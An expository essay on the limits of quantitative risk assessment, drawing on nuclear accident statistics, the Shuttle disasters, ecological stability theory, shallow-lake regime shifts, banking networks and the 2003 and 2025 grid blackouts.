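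### Dividing accidents by reactor-years

The simplest check on these estimates is to divide the number of core-melt accidents by the number of reactor-years, but people disagree about what to count.

Rose and Sweeting count four accidents at power reactors up to the end of 2011: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1967 accident in Dumfries, Scotland. Raju leaves out Dumfries and includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He also counts the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* uses the broader category of core damage.

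| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting, Fukushima as one | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy, Fukushima as one | 10 | over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

Raju thinks it is incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident. He is right about the average accident rate, because three reactors melted down and the total operating time includes all three. But his statistical test assumes that accidents are independent, and these three were not, because the same tsunami caused them all.

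The choice makes a large difference. If every reactor in the world had a one-in-20,000 chance of melting each year, the chance of at least eight independent accidents in Raju's 15,247 reactor-years would be about one in 700,000. The chance of at least six would be one in 7,000, and of at least four in Rose and Sweeting's slightly shorter record, one in 145. One in 20,000 looks too low for the world as a whole on any of these counts, but the evidence against it ranges from fairly strong to overwhelming.

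The Reactor Safety Study's estimate, however, was for US reactors, which have a better record. By Rose and Sweeting's figures, they had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one core melt at a commercial light-water plant. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one by then was 17%, so the accident does not refute the estimate. Nor does it confirm it, because one accident in that time is compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 670 to one in 150,000 per reactor-year.

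Some analysts close to the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average estimate was probably twelve times too high, though it agreed that the error bars were much too narrow. At a rate twelve times lower, the chance of a US core melt by the end of 2011 would have been only about 1.5%. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with the records of commercial and US Navy reactors and concluded that the study could not have underestimated the chance of a core melt. That was a strong conclusion to draw from so few accidents, and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima were of a type the study had covered.

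Statistical models also produce different forecasts. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012), Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque object to methods that treat accidents as independent. Their model gives more weight to recent years, and Fukushima raised its estimate of the risk for the following year tenfold. Most of the increase reflects how the model updates on new data, since the accident did not make the world's other reactors ten times more dangerous. Rose and Sweeting, by contrast, find that the rate of reported incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

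A fall in minor accidents need not mean an equal fall in disasters. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* reports that researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analysed more than 200 accidents. They found that accidents had become much less frequent, but still expected one on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima once or twice a century. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* explains that ranking accidents by their cost in dollars gives over three times as many cases as the official severity scale. The larger sample helps, but the result then depends on whether cheap accidents are a good guide to expensive ones.

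### Why a clean record proves so little

The arithmetic for joint failures of two programs also applies to reactors. At a constant rate of $\lambda$ accidents per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ reactor-years is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. To be 95% confident that core melts happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years, a regulator would therefore need about 60,000 reactor-years without one. The record up to 2012 is roughly a quarter of that length and includes several core melts.

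Manufacturers of newer reactors claim much lower rates. Raju quotes about one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR, one in 2 million for the American AP1000 and one in 10 million for a Russian design. Confirming the AP1000's figure would require about 6 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take more than 13,000 years if all of the world's 443 reactors were AP1000s.

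Evidence against a low accident estimate can arrive much sooner. If a reactor design is expected to have one meltdown in 2 million reactor-years and one happens within the first 1,000, either an event with a one-in-2,000 chance has occurred or the estimate is wrong. Raju argues that the existing accidents already rule out figures like the manufacturers', even if safety has improved exponentially over time. His calculation shows that the past fleet was far less safe than those figures. It is less convincing about new designs such as the EPR and AP1000, because none of the reactors that melted was of either design, and a change such as cooling that works without pumps could reduce the risk suddenly instead of gradually.

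Near misses provide more evidence. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began using PRA models to estimate how close each serious incident had come to damaging a core. A 1982 study of incidents from 1969 to 1979 estimated that severe core damage would occur at US plants once every 200 to 600 reactor-years. This rate is far higher than the Reactor Safety Study's figure, although Three Mile Island accounts for much of the 1982 estimate. The method also relies on the event trees it is supposed to check, because analysts use them to work out what else would have had to go wrong to damage the core.

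### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the Japanese grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, which had been designed for a wave less than half that height. Raju notes that the plant had 13 generators and lost all but one. If each had a 0.1 probability of failing independently, the probability of losing exactly twelve would be about one in 100 billion.

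No competent PRA analyst would treat the generator failures as independent, because the generators obviously belong to a common-cause group. But the standard corrections for common-cause failure would not have helped much, because they are based on equipment records that include very few tsunamis.

Besides stopping generators, the wave flooded switchgear, batteries and the seawater pumps that carried away heat. Some air-cooled generators stood above the water but were useless because the switchgear connecting them to the reactors had flooded. An analyst who counted them as a different kind of backup would have missed this dependence on the switchgear.

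A fairly simple tree could have included all of it. Suppose that a wave higher than the plant's ground level arrives once in 10,000 years and almost always destroys the cooling. That sequence alone gives a core-damage frequency of about one in 10,000 a year, which is the most that the NRC's goal allows from all causes. The hard part is estimating how often such a wave comes. The plant's PRA left tsunamis out, although the owners had reason to include them. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research and did not build a higher wall.

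The reactors then affected one another. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power to Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through shared pipes into Unit 4's building, which exploded although its reactor contained no fuel. A PRA that models one reactor at a time cannot represent these events. Interconnection also prevented damage. The only generator still working, at Unit 6, also supplied power to Unit 5, and neither reactor melted.

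Analysts had known how to assess several reactors together since at least 1983, when a PRA of the planned two-reactor plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, considered accidents that damaged both. But most later assessments, and the numerical goals they had to meet, treated each reactor separately. Even accurate figures for each reactor do not show whether an accident at the site is likely to damage one reactor or three.

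After the accident, the NRC told US plants to re-evaluate their flood and earthquake hazards. It also ordered them to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool every reactor on a site at the same time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since published a method for assessing several reactors together. Portable equipment is a sensible response to completeness uncertainty because a spare pump can help after a disaster that nobody modelled, if the pump survives.

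### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers gave him figures closer to one in 100. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated one failure in 300 flights, while their managers said one in 100,000.

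The managers' figure did not come from a PRA. NASA reasoned that success had to be almost certain because the Shuttle carried people, and set aside the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about one in 25 of which had failed. The figure is therefore poor evidence about how well PRA works, though it shows what can happen when an organisation has a number unsupported by analysis.

Later studies came closer to the actual loss rate. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis defends the method and cites an early PRA that put the chance of losing the vehicle on each flight between one in 230 and one in 76, with 90% confidence. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. If the chance per flight had been one in 130, near the middle of the range, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 28%. At one in 100,000, it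 would have been less than one in a million.

The agreement is less impressive because the analysts already knew about Challenger. In 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, by Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA, used what engineers had learned since to estimate the risk in each period of the programme. It put the risk at about one in ten for the early flights, falling to about one in 90 by the end. If these estimates are right, there was only about an 8% chance that all of the first 24 flights would return safely. The estimates also put the risk of the 1990s flights above the middle of the earlier range.

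Challenger's boosters had two rubber O-rings at each joint, so that the second would seal the joint if the first failed. By 1982 NASA had recognised that pressure could bend the joint and open the gap at both rings, and it no longer classed the second as a reliable backup. Cold weather also stiffened both rings. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but managers overruled them. In 1989, three years after the accident, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at the launch temperature was at least 13%.

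Columbia broke up in 2003 after insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the front of its left wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck carried out a PRA of the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles. They identified debris from the tank's insulation as a danger and showed which tiles mattered most. Their study did not cover the carbon panels on the edge of the wing, where the foam struck, but NASA could have used it to ask what else the foam might hit.

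### Sorting the mistakes

The critique predicts that assessments fail mainly because they treat connected parts as independent. These cases give it partial support.

| Case | Kind of mistake | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric's 1966 figure | Wrong independence | The company multiplied the failure rates of three subsystems |
| The Reactor Safety Study's error range | Poor data | Analysts had few records and applied results from two reactors to 98 more |
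| Three Mile Island | Ignored warning | The study had stressed small leaks and operator error |
| Fukushima | Missing scenario and ignored warning | The plant's PRA left out tsunamis, and managers did not act on the 2008 calculation |
| One in 100,000 for the Shuttle | Poor data | Managers set aside the record of earlier rockets |
| Challenger | Ignored warning and wrong independence | Cold and bending affected both O-rings, and managers overruled the engineers |
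| Columbia | Ignored warning and missing scenario | Foam had fallen before, but the PRA covered only tiles |

Ignored warnings appear most often in the table, and a better model would not have helped much with those. The categories overlap, though. Leaving a tsunami out of a model has the same effect as assuming that the generators fail independently, so a critic could reasonably move Fukushima to the first category. The table is also biased towards failure, because it omits cases where a PRA led engineers to fix a weakness and no accident followed.

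### Does Apostolakis's defence work?

Apostolakis thinks critics attach too much importance to the final number. In his view, engineers use PRA alongside traditional safety rules to find out how a system can fail and which failures deserve attention. He also thinks they should not use a result until independent experts have reviewed it.

Two examples support the use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Engineers using an older method had listed 313 ways in which the Shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail, and had marked 106 as critical. A PRA found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the risk, and two of those were not among the 106. At a chemical weapons incinerator under construction in Tooele, Utah, a PRA found that explosive vapour could collect in an airlock, so engineers added a vent.

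In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018), the safety consultant Keith Miller says he gained no safety insights from ten years of working with quantitative risk assessments in the process industries. He notes that most recorded leaks come from worn seals and loose bolts, which rarely cause major accidents, so the data cover the wrong events. He also doubts that analysts can rely on comparisons between options when the absolute numbers are uncertain. He is right if the errors differ between two options, because the worse one may then look better. But if both estimates are ten times too high for the same reason, their order does not change. Miller's experience is with oil and gas plants, and it does not refute the discoveries at Tooele or in the Shuttle.

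In *Human Reliability Analysis*, French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) distinguish formative assessments, which improve a design, from summative ones, which supply a number for a decision such as whether to license a plant. They consider the methods for assessing human error useful for the first purpose but not good enough for the second. At Chernobyl, for instance, pressure to finish an experiment on time led the operators to compromise several safeguards at once, and a separate error rate for each safeguard would not have captured this.

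Completeness uncertainty does little damage to formative uses of an assessment. For example, the vapour in the airlock was dangerous whatever else the analysts had missed. Completeness uncertainty does much more damage when an assessment is used to justify removing a safeguard, which Apostolakis sees as a benefit of a mature PRA. If a model omits floods, a watertight door adds nothing to the plant's calculated safety, and an analyst may mistakenly conclude that the plant can do without it. Apostolakis's insistence on keeping traditional safety rules partly addresses this problem, but the rules protect against missing scenarios only while they stay in force.

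Peer review also has limits. The Lewis group found serious faults in the Reactor Safety Study, and NUREG-1150 improved after its reviews. An outside committee quoted by the NRC called NUREG-1150 "a good report". But reviewers usually share the analysts' training and have read the same accident reports. Just as separate teams writing the same program can make the same mistakes, a scenario that is hard for one expert to imagine is probably hard for the next. A reviewer from another field, such as a geologist who studies old tsunamis, may therefore add more than another reactor engineer.

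Apostolakis also lists what PRA handles badly, including operators' mistakes during an accident, software, safety culture and design errors. These are the areas where Perrow and Leveson look for the causes of accidents. He says experienced analysts become more suspicious as reported probabilities get lower.

The Reactor Safety Study had judged that the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel was too unlikely to affect the total risk. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC later estimated the chance that the plant's condition would have led to core damage at about six in 1,000. The event trees already included a hole of that size and the pumps that would respond to it, but they gave no reason to expect the hole.

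NUREG-1150 advised caution about any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because events the analysts had not considered might matter more than the ones they had. Two of the study's five plants had frequencies below that threshold from internal failures alone. The manufacturers' figures that Raju quotes are 14 to 100 times lower than the threshold.

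## What ecology shows about interconnection and stability

Unlike a reactor, a food web has no design that shows its connections. Ecologists have argued for decades about whether having many connections makes a food web more or less stable. Until about 1970, most thought it made the web more stable. Robert MacArthur argued in 1955 that a web with many alternative pathways keeps working when one fails. For example, a fox that eats both rabbits and voles can survive a bad year for rabbits. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, showed that this reasoning does not hold in general.

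### May's limit

May imagined a community of $S$ species whose populations are steady. After a small disturbance, each species on its own would return to its usual numbers at a rate of 1. He then connected the species at random. Each species affects each other species with probability $C$, called the connectance. The strength of each effect is a random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size of $s$. May found that a large community is almost certainly stable if

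$$s\sqrt{SC} < 1,$$

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. If $s$ is 0.3 and $C$ is 0.2, the left side is 0.95 for 50 species and 1.04 for 60. Ten more species make the community unstable, although every species in it would be stable alone.

The reason is easier to see if a disturbance is treated as a mixture of patterns, each of which grows or fades at its own rate. Without connections, they all fade at a rate of 1. Random connections make some patterns fade faster and others more slowly, changing their rates by up to about $s\sqrt{SC}$. The slowest-fading pattern in the community of 50 therefore fades at a rate of about 0.05, twenty times more slowly than it would without connections, and in the community of 60 the equivalent pattern grows. The square root appears because the roughly $SC$ effects on each species are a mix of positive and negative, and partly cancel.

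An assessor who examined each species separately would have found nothing wrong with either community, so May's result supports the claim that interconnection matters. It gives much less support to the claim that linear models and independence assumptions are useless, because May used both. As *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) explains, he replaced the community's non-linear equations with a linear approximation that holds near equilibrium, and drew the interaction strengths independently of one another. "Unstable" here means only that a small disturbance will grow. The linear equations do not show whether the populations then die out, settle into a repeating cycle or reach another equilibrium.

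May also found that the arrangement of the links matters. In one example, almost no random communities of 12 species were stable when 15% of the possible links were present. When he put the same number of links into three separate blocks of four species, 35% of the communities were stable. Since the blocks do not affect one another, this figure is the chance that a single block is stable, about 70%, cubed. This arrangement is an extreme case of Simon's near decomposability, with no links between the blocks.

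### Why real food webs persist

Coral reefs and tropical forests contain many species and have lasted a long time. May did not think his result made them impossible. He suggested that evolution had produced a small and unusual subset of all possible communities, and later researchers tried to find out what makes this subset unusual.

In May's model, the effect of foxes on rabbits is independent of the effect of rabbits on foxes. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, drew the two effects as a pair. One effect is positive and the other negative in a predator-prey pair, both are negative in a competitive pair, and both are positive in a mutualistic pair, such as a flower and its pollinator. The limit on $s\sqrt{SC}$ then depends on the type of pair. The last column applies their formulas to the values of $s$ and $C$ used above.

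| Type of interaction | Limit on $s\sqrt{SC}$ | Largest stable community |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 2.75 | about 420 species |
| Random | 1 | about 55 species |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | 0.61 | about 20 species |

The average strength of the effects is the same in all three rows, so the differences come from how the effects are paired. If rabbits become more common, foxes do too, and the extra foxes reduce the number of rabbits again. If a flower becomes more common, so does its pollinator, and the extra pollinators help the flower spread further. Competition also reinforces a disturbance, because a species that becomes more common suppresses its rival and so faces less competition. If every interaction is mutualistic, the effects all push in the same direction and no longer cancel, so their combined strength grows in proportion to the number of species instead of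 its square root.

The version published in 2012, also titled *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, adds that predator-prey webs can be stable at any size if the effects of predator and prey on each other are tightly coupled in each pair. Perrow associated tight coupling with accidents, but in these webs it corrects disturbances. Neither the number of connections nor their tightness therefore shows whether a system is dangerous.

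Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's prediction on 116 food webs from around the world. They took the webs from models that fisheries managers use to balance what each group of species eats against what it produces. Neither the number of species, the connectance nor the strength of interactions had any relationship with stability. (Other researchers have found both positive and negative relationships, according to *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*.)

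To find out why, Jacquet and colleagues shuffled the webs to remove one feature at a time. Real webs have many weak links and a few strong ones. When they replaced this pattern with link strengths that followed a bell curve, the webs became less stable and May's relationship reappeared, with complexity accounting for 64% of the variation in stability. Removing the correlation between each predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator also brought the relationship back, but complexity then accounted for only 20% of the variation.

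Allesina and Tang, by contrast, had found that weak links made their predator-prey webs less stable. The size of the webs may explain the difference. Random-matrix theory describes very large webs, but the real ones had only 6 to 54 species or groups, so a few strongly linked species could dominate. The test covered only small disturbances, and the researchers had no data on how strongly each species limits its own numbers. The researchers also assumed in their models that each web was in balance, so webs that had already collapsed were unlikely to be included.

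If the connections in a system are known, they need not be treated as random. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026), which reuses the title of May's original article, uses tests from control theory to determine whether a particular set of connections is stable.

### Returning quickly and lasting long

A system can return quickly to equilibrium after small disturbances and still be easy to destroy. A year after May's result, the ecologist C. S. Holling separated these two properties in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He used "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and persist.

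The spruce budworm, an insect in the forests of eastern Canada, shows how a system can have little stability but a lot of resilience. It is usually very rare, but it had broken out six times since the early 1700s, each time when a run of dry years coincided with plenty of mature fir. Each outbreak killed most of the mature fir. Without outbreaks, fir would crowd out the spruce and birch, and without young fir growing back, the budworm would run out of food. The large swings in numbers therefore keep the budworm and all three kinds of tree in the forest.

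Lake Michigan's trout had the opposite combination. The catch varied around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed almost to nothing by the 1950s. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes after people built a canal. Lampreys were still few when the trout collapsed, but fishing had probably already pushed the stock close to its limit. Holling thought that if the lamprey had not arrived, some other shock would have had the same effect. That is hard to test, but the case shows that catches can stay steady for four decades while the risk of collapse grows.

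Holling pictured a population as a ball rolling in a bowl. Stability depends on how steep the sides are near the bottom, and resilience depends on how far the ball can roll before it goes over the rim. May's limit applies only to stability near the bottom. A community with more species might fluctuate more, as May's model implies, but still be more likely to persist because it might have several bowls to settle in.

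Holling wanted to measure resilience, and suggested doing so by estimating a population's probability of extinction from how much its numbers vary. He thought ecologists paid too much attention to equilibrium and too little to the probability of extinction. He also recommended managing nature so that it can absorb surprises, which he said requires no precise ability to predict the future. Taken alone, that recommendation could seem to support the view that systemic risks cannot usefully be quantified.

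### A lake with two states

Shallow lakes are the standard example of a regime shift, a large and lasting change when a system passes a threshold. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two self-sustaining states. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and fish stir up the bare sediment, and fish eat the unsheltered animals, so the algae multiply and keep the water murky.

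Suppose farms slowly add nutrients to a clear lake. Its underwater plants limit the algae for a long time, but eventually the water becomes too cloudy for them, they die, and the lake turns murky. Cutting the nutrients back to their earlier level does not restore the plants, because the water is still too dark. In the computer model that *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* uses, a lake clears again only at a much lower nutrient load than the one at which it turned murky. Between the two thresholds either state is possible, and a strong disturbance, such as mowing the plants, can tip the lake from one to the other.

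An analyst who fits a line to past doses and responses can miss an abrupt shift. In an invented example, a lake turns murky when the nutrient load rises above 10 and clears only when it falls below 4. The analyst has measured algae at loads from 1 to 9 while the lake was clear, and the line fits perfectly.

| Nutrient load | Algae predicted by the line | Algae as the load rises | Algae as the load falls |
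|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 96 |
| 11 | 15 | 102 | 102 |

At a load of 11, the prediction is too low by a factor of nearly seven. More measurements of the clear lake would make the analyst more confident without improving the prediction. At a load of 8, the prediction is either right or badly wrong depending on the lake's history, which the model does not include. Emmy Wassénius and Beatrice Crona have this kind of mistake in mind when they list threshold effects and reliance on past data among the problems facing risk assessment in Stockholm University's *Five reasons current risk assessments don't work* (2022).

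Treating years as independent causes a further error. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a storm washes in enough nutrients to turn the lake murky. An analyst who treats each year separately would expect one murky year in twenty. If the lake stays murky once it has changed, the expected number over twenty years is about eight. An event tree can represent this persistence, but only if the analyst knows that the lake has two states and roughly where the threshold lies.

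Real lakes often change more gradually than the two-state account suggests, because plants in shallow areas can survive after those in deeper water have died. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) reject that account as an explanation of long-term changes in shallow lakes' chlorophyll, a common measure of algae. Researchers understand the two-state mechanism well but still dispute how many lakes it applies to.

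### Early warnings

If analysts could detect an approaching threshold, they would not need to know its location in advance. Theory suggests a way to do this. As a system nears a tipping point between two stable states, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, much like May's community of 50 species. Suppose that a share $a$ of any disturbance remains a month later, and that new random disturbances of constant size keep arriving. The variance of the system is then proportional to

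$$\frac{1}{1 - a^2}.$$

If $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples and each month's reading becomes more like the previous one. Both changes are possible early-warning signals.

Early warning signals have appeared in practice. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and the similarity between successive measurements both rose before the lake shifted. However, the experimenters knew they were pushing the lake towards a shift, while a lake manager has to decide whether one is coming.

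O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals in conditions closer to those a manager faces, using long records from nine lakes, including some records with no shift. They analysed algae and the tiny animals that eat them separately, and classified only four of the 18 resulting cases as shifts across a tipping point. Several other cases changed abruptly for different reasons. For instance, a sudden jump in nutrients can transform a lake without any period of slow recovery to detect.

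Most signals did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined data on several kinds of plankton, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, and the margin of error included 50% even for the yearly figure. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers had cleaned the data in the ways that worked best on lakes that did shift. The next table shows the two kinds of mistake in monthly data for EWSNet, a machine-learning program, and for the most balanced statistical signal.

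| Method | Shifts missed | False alarms when no such shift was coming |
|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, trained on unscaled data | 8% | 80% |
| EWSNet, trained on scaled data | 88% | 23% |
| Most balanced statistical signal | 38% | 51% |

Most alarms from the first version of EWSNet would be false. The researchers had 44 series of measurements that led up to a shift and 242 that did not, so 15% of the series preceded one. At the rates in the table, the program would raise about 234 alarms across them, of which about 40, or 17%, would be correct. An alarm would therefore barely change a manager's estimate of the chance of a shift. It might still be worth acting on if the response were easy and a missed shift very harmful, but then the manager could reasonably act without waiting for the alarm.

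EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it to each system. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did not do this, and their classification of the shifts was a best guess. They suggest measuring a lake's loss of resilience directly, whether or not the lake has a tipping point. That would avoid assuming two stable states, but it needs good data on how the species affect one another.

### Banks as ecosystems

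May later applied these ideas to finance. In 2011 he and Andrew Haldane, of the Bank of England, compared banking networks with food webs and the networks through which diseases spread. They argued that before the 2008 crisis, banks had used increasingly elaborate financial instruments that seemed to carry little risk for each bank, while almost nobody considered their effect on the whole system.

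Diversification can make each bank safer while making it more likely that all banks fail together. Suppose there are three banks and three kinds of asset, and each asset has a 10% chance of crashing, independently of the others. If each bank holds a different asset and fails when that asset crashes, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Now suppose each bank spreads its money equally over the three assets and fails only if at least two of them crash. Each bank's chance of failing drops to 2.8%, but because the banks hold the same assets, they all fail together, so the chance that all three fail rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. A regulator who assessed one bank at a time would see only the improvement. Ordinary probability is enough to find the problem if the assets, rather than the banks, are treated as the independent units.

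The physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on such comparisons. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reports that he wanted rigorous statistical tests of any simple model or analogy first, and asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable, and thought it essential that research on banking risk use what other fields had learned about networks.

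Johnson's objection is strongest against borrowing numbers from ecology. May's limit applies to any system of equations near equilibrium, but its value of 1 assumes random links, and banks choose whom to lend to. The survival of real food webs also doesn't show that banking networks are stable, because unstable webs have had a long time to disappear, while governments often rescue banks that would otherwise fail. In a panic, one bank's sales push down prices and force other banks to sell, which pushes prices down further. This looks more like the way flowers and pollinators reinforce each other's growth or decline than the self-correcting relationship between foxes and rabbits.

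Lux's point holds for the method. Ecologists learned which features keep food webs stable by removing them one at a time from models of real webs, and a central bank with records of who owes money to whom could do the same. But it would have much less to check the results against, because such records exist for few banking crises.

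## Cascades in power grids and other networks

Researchers have more data on power grid failures than on banking crises. Utilities record every line failure, including the many that customers never notice, so researchers can test theories of how failures spread against these records.

Electricity flows along all the routes between power stations and customers, with more flowing along those that impede it least. When a line goes out of service, its load shifts at once to other lines, some of them far away. A heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags. If it touches a tree or carries too much current, a protective device called a relay disconnects it, and its load also shifts to other lines.

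### Ohio, August 2003

The worst blackout in US history began on 14 August 2003 with ordinary failures in northern Ohio.

1. Shortly after 2 p.m., the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility, stopped working. The operators did not notice.
2. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three large lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall and disconnected. The first was carrying less than half its rated load. Each loss added to the load on the remaining lines.
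3. Over the next half hour, more than a dozen smaller lines failed.
4. At 4:06, a relay on another large line responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected it.
5. Power surged onto other routes around the Great Lakes. Within about seven minutes, lines and generators had disconnected across the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). In its final report, the task force blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power around FirstEnergy, according to OGJ's *Task force* (2004). Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying it raises voltage, and absorbing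 it lowers voltage.

The overgrown trees were a common cause of the first three failures. The shifting load made the lines dependent on each other in a different way, because each failure changed the conditions in which the other lines operated.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, to keep working after it loses any one of them. Suppose three identical lines run side by side, and each can carry 100 units. If they carry 180 in total, losing one leaves 90 on each of the others, and the grid passes. If they carry 210, losing one leaves 105 on each, and the grid fails, although each line was carrying only 70 beforehand.

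The rule therefore accounts for how lines affect one another, but not for dependence between the initial failures. It assumes that these failures happen one at a time and that operators can adjust the grid before the next one. This assumption fails when a storm brings down two lines, a faulty relay disconnects a healthy line, or an alarm failure hides the first loss. FirstEnergy's grid met the rule at 3:05 p.m. on the day of the 2003 blackout. Investigators later simulated more than 800 single losses and found that the grid could have survived any of them at that time. Thirty-six minutes later it had lost three large lines, and the operators had made no adjustments because they did not know the lines were out.

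Testing combinations of losses is much harder than testing single ones. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) describe the methods for simulating single losses as mature and those for long sequences of losses as immature. Their model of the Polish grid has 2,886 lines and transformers, which form about 4.2 million possible pairs and 4 billion possible groups of three.

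### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, in March 2026. The report calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. The cascade spread because the voltage was too high.

A lightly loaded line supplies reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and other generators may disconnect to protect themselves. The timeline comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings.

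| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | The voltage begins to vary significantly |
| Around midday | Operators damp oscillations in the grid, which also raises the voltage, though it stays within the normal range |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
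| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The last five events took 24 seconds. Several safeguards worked against one another. Operators succeeded in damping the oscillations, but this lightened the load on the lines, which raises voltage. They had disconnected shunt reactors when the oscillations made the voltage low, and had to reconnect them manually. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. Generators then disconnected to protect themselves, which raised the voltage for the others. Automatic defences cut off pumps and customers, a sensible response to a shortage of generation, but this lightened the load on the lines further and so could not stop a cascade of high voltage. In Ohio in 2003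 the voltage was too low, and investigators thought that cutting off enough customers in time could have prevented the blackout.

Other weaknesses left the grid with little safety margin. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required, and the rules did not specify how quickly they should respond. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, only slightly below the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed up to 420. Some generators' protection settings did not meet the requirements.

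Planners had found no violations of the N-1 rule before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. The official scale for classifying incidents also failed to register the problem. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the full report reposted as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

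The panel recommended that generators respond to changes in voltage, that their protection settings suit the grid's needs, and that defence plans cover rapid voltage changes. It also called for better monitoring of oscillations and better preparation for restarting the grid. Digital Substation reports that the investigators had too few measuring devices to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

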